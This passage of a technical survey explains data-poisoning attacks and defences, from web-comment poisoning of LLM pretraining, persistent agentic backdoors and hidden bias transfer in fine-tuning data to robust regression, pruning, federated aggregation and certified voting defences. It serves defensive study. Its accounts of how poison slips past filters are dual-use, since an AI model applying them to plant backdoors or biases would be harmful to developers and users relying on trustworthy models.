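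Poisoned documents this rare are hard to filter out. If the other documents were about as long as the poisoned ones, the 13-billion-parameter model trained on some 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly flagged one clean document in a thousand would flag about 155,000 of them, along with at most 250 poisoned ones. The spectral guarantee doesn't help either, because with such a small share of poisoned documents it would require a gap of about 1,900 standard deviations.

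Souly and colleagues left open whether such a backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors making an AI agent run a chosen command survived three standard kinds of later training on clean data. Developers therefore can't count on those stages to remove backdoors planted earlier.

### What ordinary web curation removes

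Poisoned text can only have an effect if it reaches the training set, and developers already discard most of what they collect from the web for reasons unrelated to security. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (July 2026) introduced HALFLIFE, a method for estimating how much poisoned text survives this process, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They studied comments that outsiders post on other people's web pages.

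They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. On copies of such pages they replaced real comments with test content. The software that turns a web page into plain text kept 71.9% of it. They then ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an openly documented training set. The filters kept 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of the pages that reached them, or about 5.5% altogether. The whole product is

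$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about 0.13%. Starting with 100,000 web pages, the numbers run as follows.

| Step | Share kept | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Heuristic filters (rules on length, repetition, symbols and blocked sites) | 28.8% | 704 |
| Language filter (keeps English) | 40.4% | 284 |
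| Quality filter (a classifier's score for the page) | 47.1% | 134 |

The filters judge whole pages. They removed nearly 95% of the poisoned pages, but also about 93% of the pages with the original comments, so they were not detecting the poison itself. If 0.13% of attempted pages end up as poisoned documents in the final set, an attacker who wanted 250 of them there would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

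The true rate could be much lower. In a separate count of pages with comment systems, fewer than a quarter let people post without an account, and counting only those would lower the rate from 0.13% to about 0.03%. Sites may also block automated posts in ways that the archive doesn't show. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites, to avoid doing harm, and tested only one set of filters. The same method can also rule out a route for poisoning, as it did when they examined more than a million advertising slots in the archive and found no advertising text for a model to learn from.

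Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this on four types of poison. Random gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents and word-for-word repetition in 1.0%. At that rate, perhaps three of 250 documents like those Souly and colleagues used would have kept their gibberish. For poison meant to unlock harmful answers, the trigger survived in 6.7% of documents, but the harmful content survived in 70%. Plain claims that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3%. Rewriting therefore removes strange strings but leaves most fluent falsehoods in place. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting as a deliberate defence against poisoning.

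Claims of this last type did affect models. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poison making up 0.1% of the text raised the preference for the attacker's favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After later training on clean examples, the poisoned model's preference was only 2.6 points higher than its clean counterpart's. The effect was much less persistent than the agents' backdoors, so persistence seems to depend on what the model learns from the poison.

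### When nothing looks wrong

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested filters on poison with no visible trigger or false claim. The attack poisons the smaller sets of questions and answers used after pretraining. One language model, instructed to favour a target such as the United Kingdom, wrote brief answers to everyday questions. The researchers then deleted any answer that mentioned the target or seemed to praise it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise. Yet other models trained on them began to name the target as their favourite, which models trained on clean answers almost never did.

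The attack survived ten data-level defences, as well as a control that deleted a tenth of the records at random. The defences included word counts, spectral signatures and three related methods, a language model as judge, and a rewrite of every answer. In the strictest test, the judge was told the target and how the attack worked, but it still flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned records. A basic version of the judge had flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. The basic judge and word counts did both catch every example of an older backdoor with an odd trigger word.

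"Survived" does not mean the defences had no effect. The table gives the share of answers in which GPT-4.1 Mini, one of the trained models, named the target as its favourite.

| Defence | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Judge that knew the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
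| Rewriting every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Rewriting more than halved the effect for three of the four targets. A classifier trained on real samples of the poison eliminated the effect when the target was Stalin, but no defence worked for all four targets.

Spectral signatures is designed to find a poisoned minority that differs from a clean majority. Draganov and colleagues poisoned every record in the dataset unless they say otherwise, which helps explain why the method failed. Deleting the oddest few per cent of such a dataset still leaves many poisoned records, so a defender needs a way to reject the whole dataset.

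The attack's main limitation is that poisoned records must make up a large share of the dataset. When the researchers mixed in clean records, 2,000 poisoned records out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, which is the same 40% share. A few hundred such records in a large dataset would therefore probably achieve little, unlike the backdoors Souly and colleagues studied, which depended on the number of poisoned records rather than their share. The tests covered only short answers and mostly a preference for a person, country or religion, so they don't show that the same method could plant dangerous skills or sabotage. The researchers also didn't formally test whether human reviewers could spot the poisoned records.

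### Asking where the data came from

Even when poisoned data looks normal, a defender can still check who supplied it. A provenance record lists where each piece of data came from, when it arrived and who has changed it since.

The utility could save a read-only copy of every meter reading on arrival. If somebody later lowered all the readings from past heatwaves by a tenth, a comparison with that copy would expose every altered value, however plausible. The comparison would miss false readings sent by the meter itself, because both copies would contain them. Similarly, a digital signature can prove which meter sent a reading and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that the meter measured correctly.

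For web text, Graf and colleagues suggest several uses of provenance. Developers could treat comments separately from the main text, give less weight to pages where anybody can post, or compare successive copies of a page to find new text. If text extraction dropped every comment, the 71.9% in their calculation would become zero, and so would the product, without anyone deciding which comments were malicious. But this would also remove all the genuine comments, and it would not block other routes, such as edits to Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues did not test any of these measures.

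*Phantom Transfer* suggests how detailed provenance records need to be. A note that a well-known language model wrote the answers would have been true but useless, because the bias came from the instructions given to the model. A buyer of the dataset would also need those instructions and some reason to believe the seller's account of them. A developer who generates the answers in-house already has both, which is a good argument for controlled sources when the dataset is small enough to produce that way. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance with checks on the whole dataset and audits of the trained model. They did not test provenance, and the case for it so far rests mostly on reasoning.

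Good records also make it easier to recover from an attack. If the utility learns in June that someone has been tampering with one substation's meter since March, it can delete that meter's readings from those months and retrain the forecaster. Without a record of which readings came from which meter, it would have to distrust the whole archive.

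## Can training limit the harm that poisoned data does?

Some poisoned records get past any filter, but the defender can change how the model learns so that these records affect it less. Such methods work well against records that are badly wrong, but are less effective when the records are only slightly wrong and all err in the same direction. In that case, several of the methods can produce a worse model than ordinary training would.

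### How far one record can pull a fit

The simplest forecaster predicts the same number every time. Suppose its archive holds five loads of 49, 50, 50, 51 and 90 megawatts, and the 90 is false. If training minimises the sum of the squared errors, the forecaster predicts the mean, 58. If the attacker had written 900 instead of 90, it would predict 220. The same problem affects regression in general, which is the fitting of any formula that predicts a number. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) notes that a small share of outliers can bias a squared-error fit by any amount.

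The slope of the loss explains this. Training settles where the pulls of all the records cancel out, and each record pulls as hard as its loss is steep. For a miss of $r$, the squared loss $r^2$ has a slope of $2r$, so a record twice as far away pulls twice as hard. The absolute loss $|r|$ has a slope of 1 or −1 at any distance. Minimising it gives the median, which is 50 whether the false reading is 90 or 900. (The MAE that trains the utility's forecaster is an absolute loss, so it already has this protection.)

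The Huber loss is a compromise. It treats small misses like the squared loss and large ones like the absolute loss, with a threshold $\delta$ between them:

$$L_\delta(r) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}r^2 & \text{if } |r| \le \delta \\ \delta\,\big(|r| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\big) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

No record can pull on the forecast with a force greater than $\delta$. With $\delta = 2$, the five readings give a forecast of 50.5, where the four true readings' combined downward pull of 2 balances the false reading's upward pull of 2. The false reading's pull is already at its maximum, so changing it from 90 to 900 doesn't change the forecast.

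This cap can be very effective when the attacker changes only the targets. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) poisoned a dataset used to predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. They added 2% false records, about the share an average contributor had supplied. Each false record described a believable patient but gave a dose at the wrong end of the allowed range. The MAE of ridge regression, a common squared-error method, rose from 8.49 to 10.99. With the Huber loss, the MAE rose only from 8.40 to 8.46.

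But the cap doesn't cover the inputs. If a forecaster multiplies an input $x$ by a weight $w$, a record's influence on $w$ is the slope of its loss times $x$, and $x$ can be huge. With 100 true records that have $x = 1$ and a target of 1, and one false record that has $x = 1{,}000$ and a target of 0, the total absolute loss is $100\,|w-1| + 1{,}000\,|w|$. This is lowest at $w = 0$, whereas the true records alone would give $w = 1$.

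Pensia, Jog and Loh (2020), in *Robust regression with covariate filtering*, first filter the inputs, removing outlying records until the rest vary about equally in every direction, and then fit with the Huber loss. They prove that for linear models the poison's effect then shrinks roughly in proportion to its share $\varepsilon$ of the data if the clean inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread, and in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ under weaker assumptions. Filtering is therefore still needed with a robust loss, but the filter can ignore the targets.

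### Trimming the records that fit worst

A capped record still affects the fit slightly, whereas trimming leaves the worst-fitting records out entirely. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version of trimming for regression, called TRIM. The defender supplies the number of clean records, $n$, and the procedure runs as follows.

1. Fit the model to $n$ records chosen at random.
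2. Measure how badly this model misses every record in the archive.
3. Keep the $n$ records with the smallest misses and fit the model again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops changing.

The aim is to find the parameters $\theta$ and the set of records $I$ that together give the lowest loss:

$$\min_{\theta,\, I} \; L(D_I, \theta) \quad \text{with} \quad |I| = n$$

For the readings 49, 50, 50, 51 and 90, the simplest starting point is a fit to all five, which forecasts their mean, 58. The errors are 9, 8, 8, 7 and 32. Trimming the record with the largest error removes the 90 and changes the forecast to 50. Another round removes the same record, so the forecast stays at 50.

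If the readings are instead 49, 50, 51, 90 and 90, and we again trim one, the remaining readings are 49, 50, 51 and 90, with a mean of 60. Both 90s are equally far from this forecast, but the trim can remove only one of the two poisoned readings, so the forecast stays at 60. Trimming two would give 50.

The procedure can settle on the wrong readings even when it keeps the right number of them. If the random start happens to be 51, 90 and 90, the forecast is 77. Those three readings are the closest to it, so the procedure stops there. Their sum of squared misses is 1,014, compared with 2 for the three true readings, so a defender who tried several starts and kept the best fit would avoid this mistake.

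Jagielski and colleagues bound the error of the best possible trimmed fit. With one poisoned record for every five clean ones, the fit's average squared error on some four-fifths of the clean records is at most 1.25 times the error of an unpoisoned least-squares model. The bound doesn't cover the remaining fifth of the clean records, which in the utility's archive could include every heatwave.

TRIM was tested on warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices, with poison making up 4% to 20% of the data. On house prices, the attack multiplied the squared error of ridge regression by 60. The Huber loss made the poisoned model another 3.3 times worse, because this attacker chose the inputs as well as the targets. RANSAC, an older method that fits random subsets and checks how many other records agree, left the error at 4.7 times its original level. TRIM's error was within 1% of the unpoisoned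 model's on all three datasets, and it ran in about 0.02 seconds.

These results made TRIM the standard defence for regression, but the tests favoured it. TRIM received the exact number of poisoned records, which no real defender knows, and the attacks were designed to damage an undefended model rather than to get past TRIM. Müller and colleagues found that, with 4% poison, a wrong guess at this number raised the error, because TRIM either kept poisoned records or removed good ones. Their version of TRIM searches for the right number.

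Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, built a stronger attack and a defence called Proda, which fits models to many small random groups of records in the hope that at least one group is clean. If 20% of the records are poisoned, a random group of ten is clean about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10}$), so fifty groups will almost certainly include a clean one. Proda then refits each model to the records it fits best and selects the model with the smallest error, although a small error doesn't prove that those records are clean.

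### When the poison fits better than the truth

Suppose the true readings are 44, 47, 50, 53 and 56, with a mean of 50, and an attacker adds two readings of 54. With no defence the forecast is 51.1. TRIM, given the correct number of false records, first discards 44 and 56 because they are furthest from the forecast. The forecast rises to 51.6, which is further from 47 than from 56. In the next round TRIM therefore discards 44 and 47, and the forecast settles at 53.4. TRIM has kept both false readings, discarded two true ones, and about tripled the error. Trying other starting points wouldn't help, because no other five readings have a smaller total squared error.

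Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, turned this weakness into a general attack. It searches for false records that do a lot of damage while staying about as far from the correct fit as an ordinary record does. The attacker can give more weight to damage or to stealth, and doesn't need to know which defence is in use. On four real datasets, when the attacker put most weight on stealth, most of the defences tested produced a worse model than using no defence. The defences included TRIM, the Huber loss and SEVER, which looks for records that pull the parameters in an unusual shared direction. Neural networks were, if anything, harder to defend than linear models.

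Stealthier poisoned records each do less harm, so the attacker needs more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think an attacker could realistically control enough records when the data comes from sensors. Most devices come from a few suppliers and share the same flaws, so someone who can break into one can break into many with little extra effort. That would apply to a utility's meters.

Their own defence, BayesClean, fits a linear model that also estimates how uncertain its predictions are, and rejects records that fall outside an interval around the prediction. Poison that conflicts with the clean data widens the interval. BayesClean doesn't require an estimate of how many records are false, and it did better than most of the other defences once poison exceeded 20% to 30% of the data. But the researchers tested it with the same general attack, not one designed against it. An attacker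 who knows the rule could try to keep every false record inside the interval.

A November 2026 experiment shows a benefit and a drawback of trimming. In *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026) trained models to predict travel costs on a small grid, then used the predictions to choose the cheapest route. They compared large random errors in the training costs with small errors meant to change which route was chosen. The table gives the average regret, which is how much more the chosen route costs than the best one.

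| Training method | Large random errors in 20% of records | Small aimed errors in 40% of records |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit to clean data | 0.826 | 0.826 |
| Ordinary fit to corrupted data | 0.960 | 0.859 |
| Huber loss | 0.927 | 0.873 |
| Trimming, given the true share | 0.854 | 0.898 |
| Zhang and colleagues' reweighting | 0.909 | 0.851 |

Trimming undid most of the damage from large errors. Against small aimed errors, it discarded clean records as often as corrupted ones and was the worst method in the table. The reweighting method did best against these errors because it weights records by their effect on decisions rather than by their prediction error, but it needs a set of clean examples for comparison. The differences in the last column are small because the aimed errors did little harm. When the researchers made the aimed errors even smaller, no method did significantly better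 than an ordinary fit, which was about as good as a fit to clean data.

If a utility retrains every month, an attacker can learn from each round where the cut-off lies and place the next false values just inside it. *Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (2024) treats this as a repeated game. In one of its strategies, the defender starts with a lenient cut-off and switches permanently to a stricter one after catching the attacker. This gives the attacker a reason to hold back, but only if the defender can recognise an attack.

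### Unlearning what the model learned too quickly

Trimming removes records that fit badly, but records that carry a backdoor may fit very well, because the trigger reliably predicts the attacker's chosen answer. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) describes a defence that exploits this good fit. A trigger that always comes with the same answer is an easy pattern, so a neural network tends to learn it within the first few passes through the data, while its loss on most ordinary records is still high. The defence has three steps.

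1. Train the network for a few passes and note its loss on each record.
2. Isolate the records with the lowest losses, perhaps 1% of the total.
3. Continue training, but now lower the loss on the remaining records while raising it on the isolated ones.

The last step amounts to

$$\min_\theta \; L(D_{\text{rest}}, \theta) - L(D_{\text{isolated}}, \theta)$$

The minus sign makes the network unlearn. This matters because the isolated set is usually too small to hold all the poison. If 500 records out of 10,000 carry the trigger and the defender isolates 100, at least 400 remain in the training data, so deleting the 100 could leave the backdoor working. Raising the loss on them trains the network not to give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present, which counteracts the effect of the other 400.

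The defence depends on the network learning the trigger faster than it learns everything else. But the network also learns some clean records quickly, such as those of quiet winter nights, because hundreds of them look much alike. Unlearning these would damage the forecaster. An attacker can also slow the learning of the trigger by making it fainter, using several different triggers, or adding records that pair the trigger with the correct answer. A fair test of the defence has to include such attacks.

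The evidence on learning speed is also mixed. An earlier study found that networks were more accurate on clean records early in training. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* argues that the study covered only simple attacks, but the disagreement suggests that the signal varies with the trigger. The method would probably have little to isolate in a dataset like that in *Phantom Transfer*, where every record carried the same faint bias.

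*Mellivora Capensis* (2024) deliberately produces a backdoored model that can separate poisoned records from clean ones. It does this by making the model unlearn records identified as clean and retraining it on the rest. The defender needs neither trusted data nor an estimate of the amount of poison. This would suit a utility with only a suspect archive, but Abad and colleagues' results from re-running published backdoor defences are a good reason to retest such methods on one's own data.

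### Repairing a finished model

Sometimes the defender gets a model that somebody else has trained, or discovers the poison only after training. The usual repair is fine-tuning, which means training the model for a short time longer on clean data, in the hope that this will remove the backdoor.

Fine-tuning alone can fail to remove a backdoor. A neural network consists of many small units, or neurons, and a backdoor may sit in neurons that respond only to the trigger. These neurons stay inactive on clean inputs, so they contribute nothing to the loss, and fine-tuning tends to leave them unchanged. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) therefore proposes running clean inputs through the network and removing the neurons that respond least before fine-tuning the rest.

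An attacker who expects pruning can put the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also use, so that the defender can't remove them without harming the model. *Fine-Pruning* tested this with an attacker who trained the whole network before handing it over, which gives far more control than supplying some of the data. Pruning the network and then fine-tuning it eliminated most of the backdoors that aimed at a particular wrong answer, even when the attacker had prepared for pruning. With a backdoor that made a traffic-sign classifier give any wrong answer, the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 29% for an ordinary attacker and from 90% to 37% for the prepared one. Fine-tuning alone did equally well against the prepared attacker, because the neurons that hold that attacker's backdoor are also active on clean inputs, so fine-tuning changes them. The defence includes pruning for attackers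 who haven't prepared, since the defender can't know in advance which kind it faces.

A success rate of 37% is still high. The backdoors in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* survived later training on clean data, which is another reason for caution, although that training was not meant to remove them.

Both repairs also need a trusted dataset. Defences that act after training generally do, according to Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. The dataset can be small, but it has to be representative. If the utility's trusted readings all come from one mild spring, the neurons that handle heatwaves will look just as inactive as those that hold a backdoor, and pruning will remove both. If the trusted readings themselves contain the trigger, fine-tuning may strengthen the backdoor.

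### When several parties train one model

In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each one uses its own data to compute an update, a list of proposed changes to the parameters, and a central server combines the updates. The server never sees the records, so it can't filter or trim them. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) that this makes it harder to detect poisoned data and to establish who supplied it.

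If the server averages the updates, a single party can move the result as far as it likes, just as the false 90 moved the mean. Robust aggregation instead combines the updates using a rule that limits each party's influence. The **coordinate-wise median** takes the median of the proposed changes to each parameter separately. **Krum** selects one party's whole update. With $m$ parties, of which at most $f$ are malicious, it scores each update by the sum of the squared distances to its $m - f - 2$ nearest neighbours, and picks the update with the lowest score.

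In an example with a single parameter, five honest utilities propose changes of 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, which average 1.0. Two malicious parties join them.

| The two malicious parties propose | Average | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 15 | 1.2 | 0.8, 1.0 or 1.2 (a tie) |
| 1.3 and 1.3 | 1.09 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Both rules resist the extreme proposals. But under the adaptive attack, shown in the second row, the plain average is the closest of the three to the honest value. Krum selects the malicious update because it has the lowest score. The two attackers send identical updates, and their honest neighbours have values of 1.2 and 1.4, so each attacker scores 0.02, while the best honest score is 0.06. The error in one round is small, but training takes many rounds, and the attackers can push in the same direction every time.

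The median needs more than half the parties to be honest. If four of seven collude, they can set it to any value. Krum's standard guarantee requires $m > 2f + 2$ for $m$ parties and $f$ attackers, so seven parties can include at most two attackers and five can include only one. The guarantee also assumes that honest updates resemble one another. A utility in a hot region may send an update that looks malicious only because its customers use more air conditioning, and a rule that ignores outliers will discard that utility's information about electricity use in hot weather.

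Counting participants makes sense only if they are independent. An attacker who can register ten fictitious participants, or break into ten real ones through the same faulty meter software, may obtain a majority. No aggregation rule can control who joins, so the server has to do that separately.

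## Can the effect of poisoned data be bounded by proof?

Some filters and robust fits come with proofs that bound a model's average error, but these proofs can't show whether false records have changed a particular prediction, such as the utility's forecast for tomorrow. A poisoning certificate gives a number $r$ for a single prediction and proves that inserting or deleting up to $r$ training records, whatever they contain, could not have changed it.

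### One record, one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a simple way to get such a proof. The method, DPA, trains many models on separate pieces of the data, so one bad record can spoil only one model. The models then vote. Voting needs a fixed set of answers, so suppose the utility only wants to know whether demand tomorrow will be low, normal or high.

1. A fixed rule, called a hash function, turns the contents of each training record into a number, and the number decides which of $k$ parts the record goes into. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by $k$.
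2. The defender trains one model on each part.
3. For a new input, every model votes for an answer, and the answer with the most votes wins.

The hash matters because it depends only on the record itself. If the utility put the first nine records into part one, the next nine into part two and so on, an attacker could change every part by inserting one record at the start, which would shift all the others by one place. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the records in each part and fix the random seed.

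An inserted or deleted record now changes one part, and so at most one vote. At worst that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. Say that out of 1,000 models, 600 vote for normal demand, 380 for high and 20 for low. The lead is 220, and it takes 110 changed votes to bring the score to 490 each. If ties go to "normal", the certificate is 110. If they go to "high", it is 109. In general, for a winner $c$ with $n_c$ votes,

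$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\,(n_{c'} + t_{c'})}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t_{c'}$ is 1 if the rival $c'$ would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down.

Altering a record counts as two changes, because the hash depends on the record's contents and may send the altered version to a different part. One part then loses a record and another gains one, so two models may change their votes. A certificate of 110 changes therefore covers 55 altered records.

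The utility can do this without a clean archive, because it counts the votes of models trained on whatever archive it has. If an attacker made at most 110 changes to that archive, undoing them would not change the answer, so the poison did not affect this prediction. This also holds for an input that contains a trigger, because the vote would have given the same answer to that input if the models had been trained on the unpoisoned archive.

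The proof also assumes nothing about what poison looks like, so a false record that would pass every filter counts the same as an absurd one. It does assume that the defender knows how many parts one act of poisoning can reach. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to data whose records depend on one another, and divides the certificate by that number. The utility's training windows overlap, so even if the hash used only each window's date, which the attacker can't change, one false reading would fall in 48 windows and might change 48 votes. The certificate of 110 would then cover two false readings.

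### What the votes cost

A certificate can't exceed $k/2$, and it reaches that limit only when the models agree unanimously. Using more parts raises the limit but leaves each model with less training data. Levine and Feizi's 2020 results show both effects. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which half of all test images were still both correctly classified and certified.

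| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

With 3,000 parts, each model learned from about 20 digits. Half of those models were wrong on a typical digit, yet the vote was right 93% of the time. Photographs are harder, and splitting the data further made the CIFAR-10 certificates smaller, because the models became too poor to agree. (The utility's year of data, split into 1,000 parts, would leave fewer than nine windows for each model.)

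Splitting hardly works on datasets with few labels. Gosch and colleagues tried it on Cora-ML, a network dataset with seven classes and few labelled examples. With 80 parts, accuracy fell from 79% to about 40%. With 281 parts, each model had four labelled examples on average, too few to cover the classes. To compensate, they let each model label further examples with its own confident predictions and train on those too. This doesn't weaken the proof, because the predictions depend only on the labels in that model's part.

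*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gets somewhat larger certificates from the same data by splitting it into smaller pieces and giving each piece to several models, so that the models' training sets overlap. Each model still trains on as much data as before, and each record still reaches the same share of the models. DPA has to assume that every poisoned record reaches a model that votes for the winning class. With overlapping training sets, if a record reaches three models and two of them already vote for the rival class, the attacker can gain only one vote from it. The new bound is therefore never worse than DPA's as long as the models vote in the same proportions. The method raised the share of certified test images by at most 3.05 percentage points on MNIST and 3.87 on CIFAR-10, and it requires several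 times as many models.

### How many flips does it take to turn one model?

DPA assumes that a single bad record can make a model output any prediction. That may be reasonable for a model trained on 20 images of digits, but it is very pessimistic for one trained on 5,000 photographs. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, April 2026) introduces EnsembleCert, which replaces this assumption with a count of how many bad labels it would take to change each model's prediction.

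EnsembleCert deals with an attacker who can change labels but not images. The hash can then ignore the label, so an example with a flipped label stays in the same part and affects at most one vote instead of two. For every model and class, EnsembleCert calculates how many labels the attacker must flip to make that model choose that class. It then finds the fewest flips that could overturn the vote. Suppose ten models vote seven to three, and ties go to the leader. Two changed votes make it five all, so the attacker needs three, and DPA certifies two flips. If changing the vote of any of the seven models takes at least 40 flips, the attacker needs at least 120, and the certificate rises to 119.

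On CIFAR-10, splitting the training data into ten parts gave a median certificate of 219 label flips, against 173 with 1,000 parts. On MNIST, 12 parts gave 356 and 1,200 parts gave 82. These comparisons are between ensembles of the same kind of model. Levine and Feizi's label-flipping variant of DPA, in which the models first learned general features from all the images, had already reached higher medians in 2020, at best 392 on CIFAR-10 and 645 on MNIST, though the two papers compute the median slightly differently. The new results are therefore better evidence against splitting the data into many parts than evidence that EnsembleCert is the strongest defence available. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found that one model trained on all the data usually had better certificates than an ensemble of the same kind of model.

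The number of label flips needed to change a prediction can be counted exactly because an infinitely wide neural network behaves like a much simpler method. In this method, each training label adds a positive or negative amount to a total, and the amount is larger the more its image resembles the new one. With two classes and training that strongly penalises large parameters, the sign of the total determines the answer. For example, suppose five labels contribute 5, 4, 3, 2 and −2, for a total of 12. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. If the attacker flips the label that contributes 5, the total falls to 2 and the answer stays the same. If they also flip the label that contributes 4, the total falls to −6 and the answer changes. The attacker's best choice is always to flip the labels that contribute the largest amounts supporting the current answer, so this prediction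 is safe against any one flip but not against two.

Real networks have finite width, and the difference from the infinite case shrinks only slowly as they get wider, so the count is approximate for an ordinary network. A defender who wants the exact guarantee has to use the simpler method itself.

### Following every step of training

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, leave the usual training procedure mostly alone and train one model. Alongside it, their method, Abstract Gradient Training, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter, between which the parameter must lie whatever the attacker did. At the start both limits equal the parameter's initial value. At each step the method works out the smallest and largest slope the loss could have, $\Delta_L$ and $\Delta_U$, given any parameters within the current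 limits and any permitted poison in the current batch of records. It then moves the limits, with $\alpha$ as the step size:

$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \alpha\,\Delta_U \qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - \alpha\,\Delta_L$$

After training, the defender computes a range of possible outputs for a new input, allowing each parameter to take any value between its limits. For a forecaster, this range is more convenient than a vote because it is already an interval in megawatts.

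The problem is that the limits move further apart during training. Suppose a forecaster always predicts the same load $\theta$, which starts at 40 megawatts, and is trained on batches of ten loads that average 50 megawatts. The attacker may change one load per batch by up to 10 megawatts, which moves the batch average by up to 1 megawatt. The loss is half the squared error, so its slope is $\theta$ minus the batch average. The step size is 0.5.

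After one step, $\theta$ lies between 44.5 and 45.5, exactly the range an attacker could achieve. In the second step, the slope can be anything from −6.5 to −3.5, and the formula gives new limits of 46.25 and 48.75. No attacker could reach 46.25, because $\theta$ would have to start at 44.5 and move by the slope that belongs to 45.5. The true limits are 46.75 and 48.25. Every further step adds such impossible combinations. After ten steps, the computed limits are about 113 megawatts apart, but an attacker could make $\theta$ vary by at most 2 megawatts.

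The bounds are also looser for networks with many parameters, because the method picks the most harmful records for each parameter separately, while a real attacker would have to use the same records for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues get useful bounds mainly with large batches and short training. They count the budget per batch, so a budget of 100 poisoned records allows up to 100 in every batch, and an archive of many batches could contain far more.

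They tested it on household electricity consumption, with a small network and batches of 10,000 records. The bounds on the squared error got looser with a bigger network or a higher learning rate and tighter with a bigger batch. They write that on MNIST with flipped labels there is "no setting in which AGT outperforms DPA". However, AGT typically less than doubles the training time, whereas that DPA ensemble had 3,000 models. Mohgaonkar and colleagues say the bounds become vacuous within a few training steps, especially with many classes. A later version of the method, in *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025), computes tighter bounds with mixed-integer programming, a more exact form of optimisation.

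### Training with noise

Differential privacy was invented to protect the people whose data a model learns from, but it also limits how much any one false record can affect the model. Training is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if it involves enough randomness that changing one record never multiplies the probability of any outcome by more than $e^{\varepsilon}$. In neural networks, a guarantee of this kind usually comes from capping each record's gradient and adding random noise at every step.

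Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a bound on poisoning. Imagine the attacker changing the clean data $D$ into the poisoned data $D'$ one record at a time. Each change contributes a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so after $k$ changes

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid D') \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}\, P(\text{outcome} \mid D).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and ten poisoned records, the factor is $e$, or about 2.7. If training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a forecaster that badly underestimates heatwaves, ten poisoned records can raise that chance to 2.7% at most. To raise it to 50%, the attacker needs at least 40 poisoned records. But the factor grows exponentially with the number of records, and at 100 it is about 22,000, which makes the bound useless.

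Many practical methods satisfy only a weaker version of the definition, which allows an extra probability $\delta$ per changed record. For ten changed records with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this adds about $16\delta$ to the bound, so the defender needs a very small $\delta$.

The bound applies to probabilities before training, so it doesn't show that the one model the utility ends up with is sound. To certify a single prediction, the defender has to train many models with fresh noise and let them vote. If 90% of such models would answer "normal" and 10% "high", then after ten changes at least $0.9/e \approx 33\%$ would still answer "normal" and at most $0.1e \approx 27\%$ would answer "high", so "normal" stays ahead. With eleven changes the two ranges overlap, and the proof fails.

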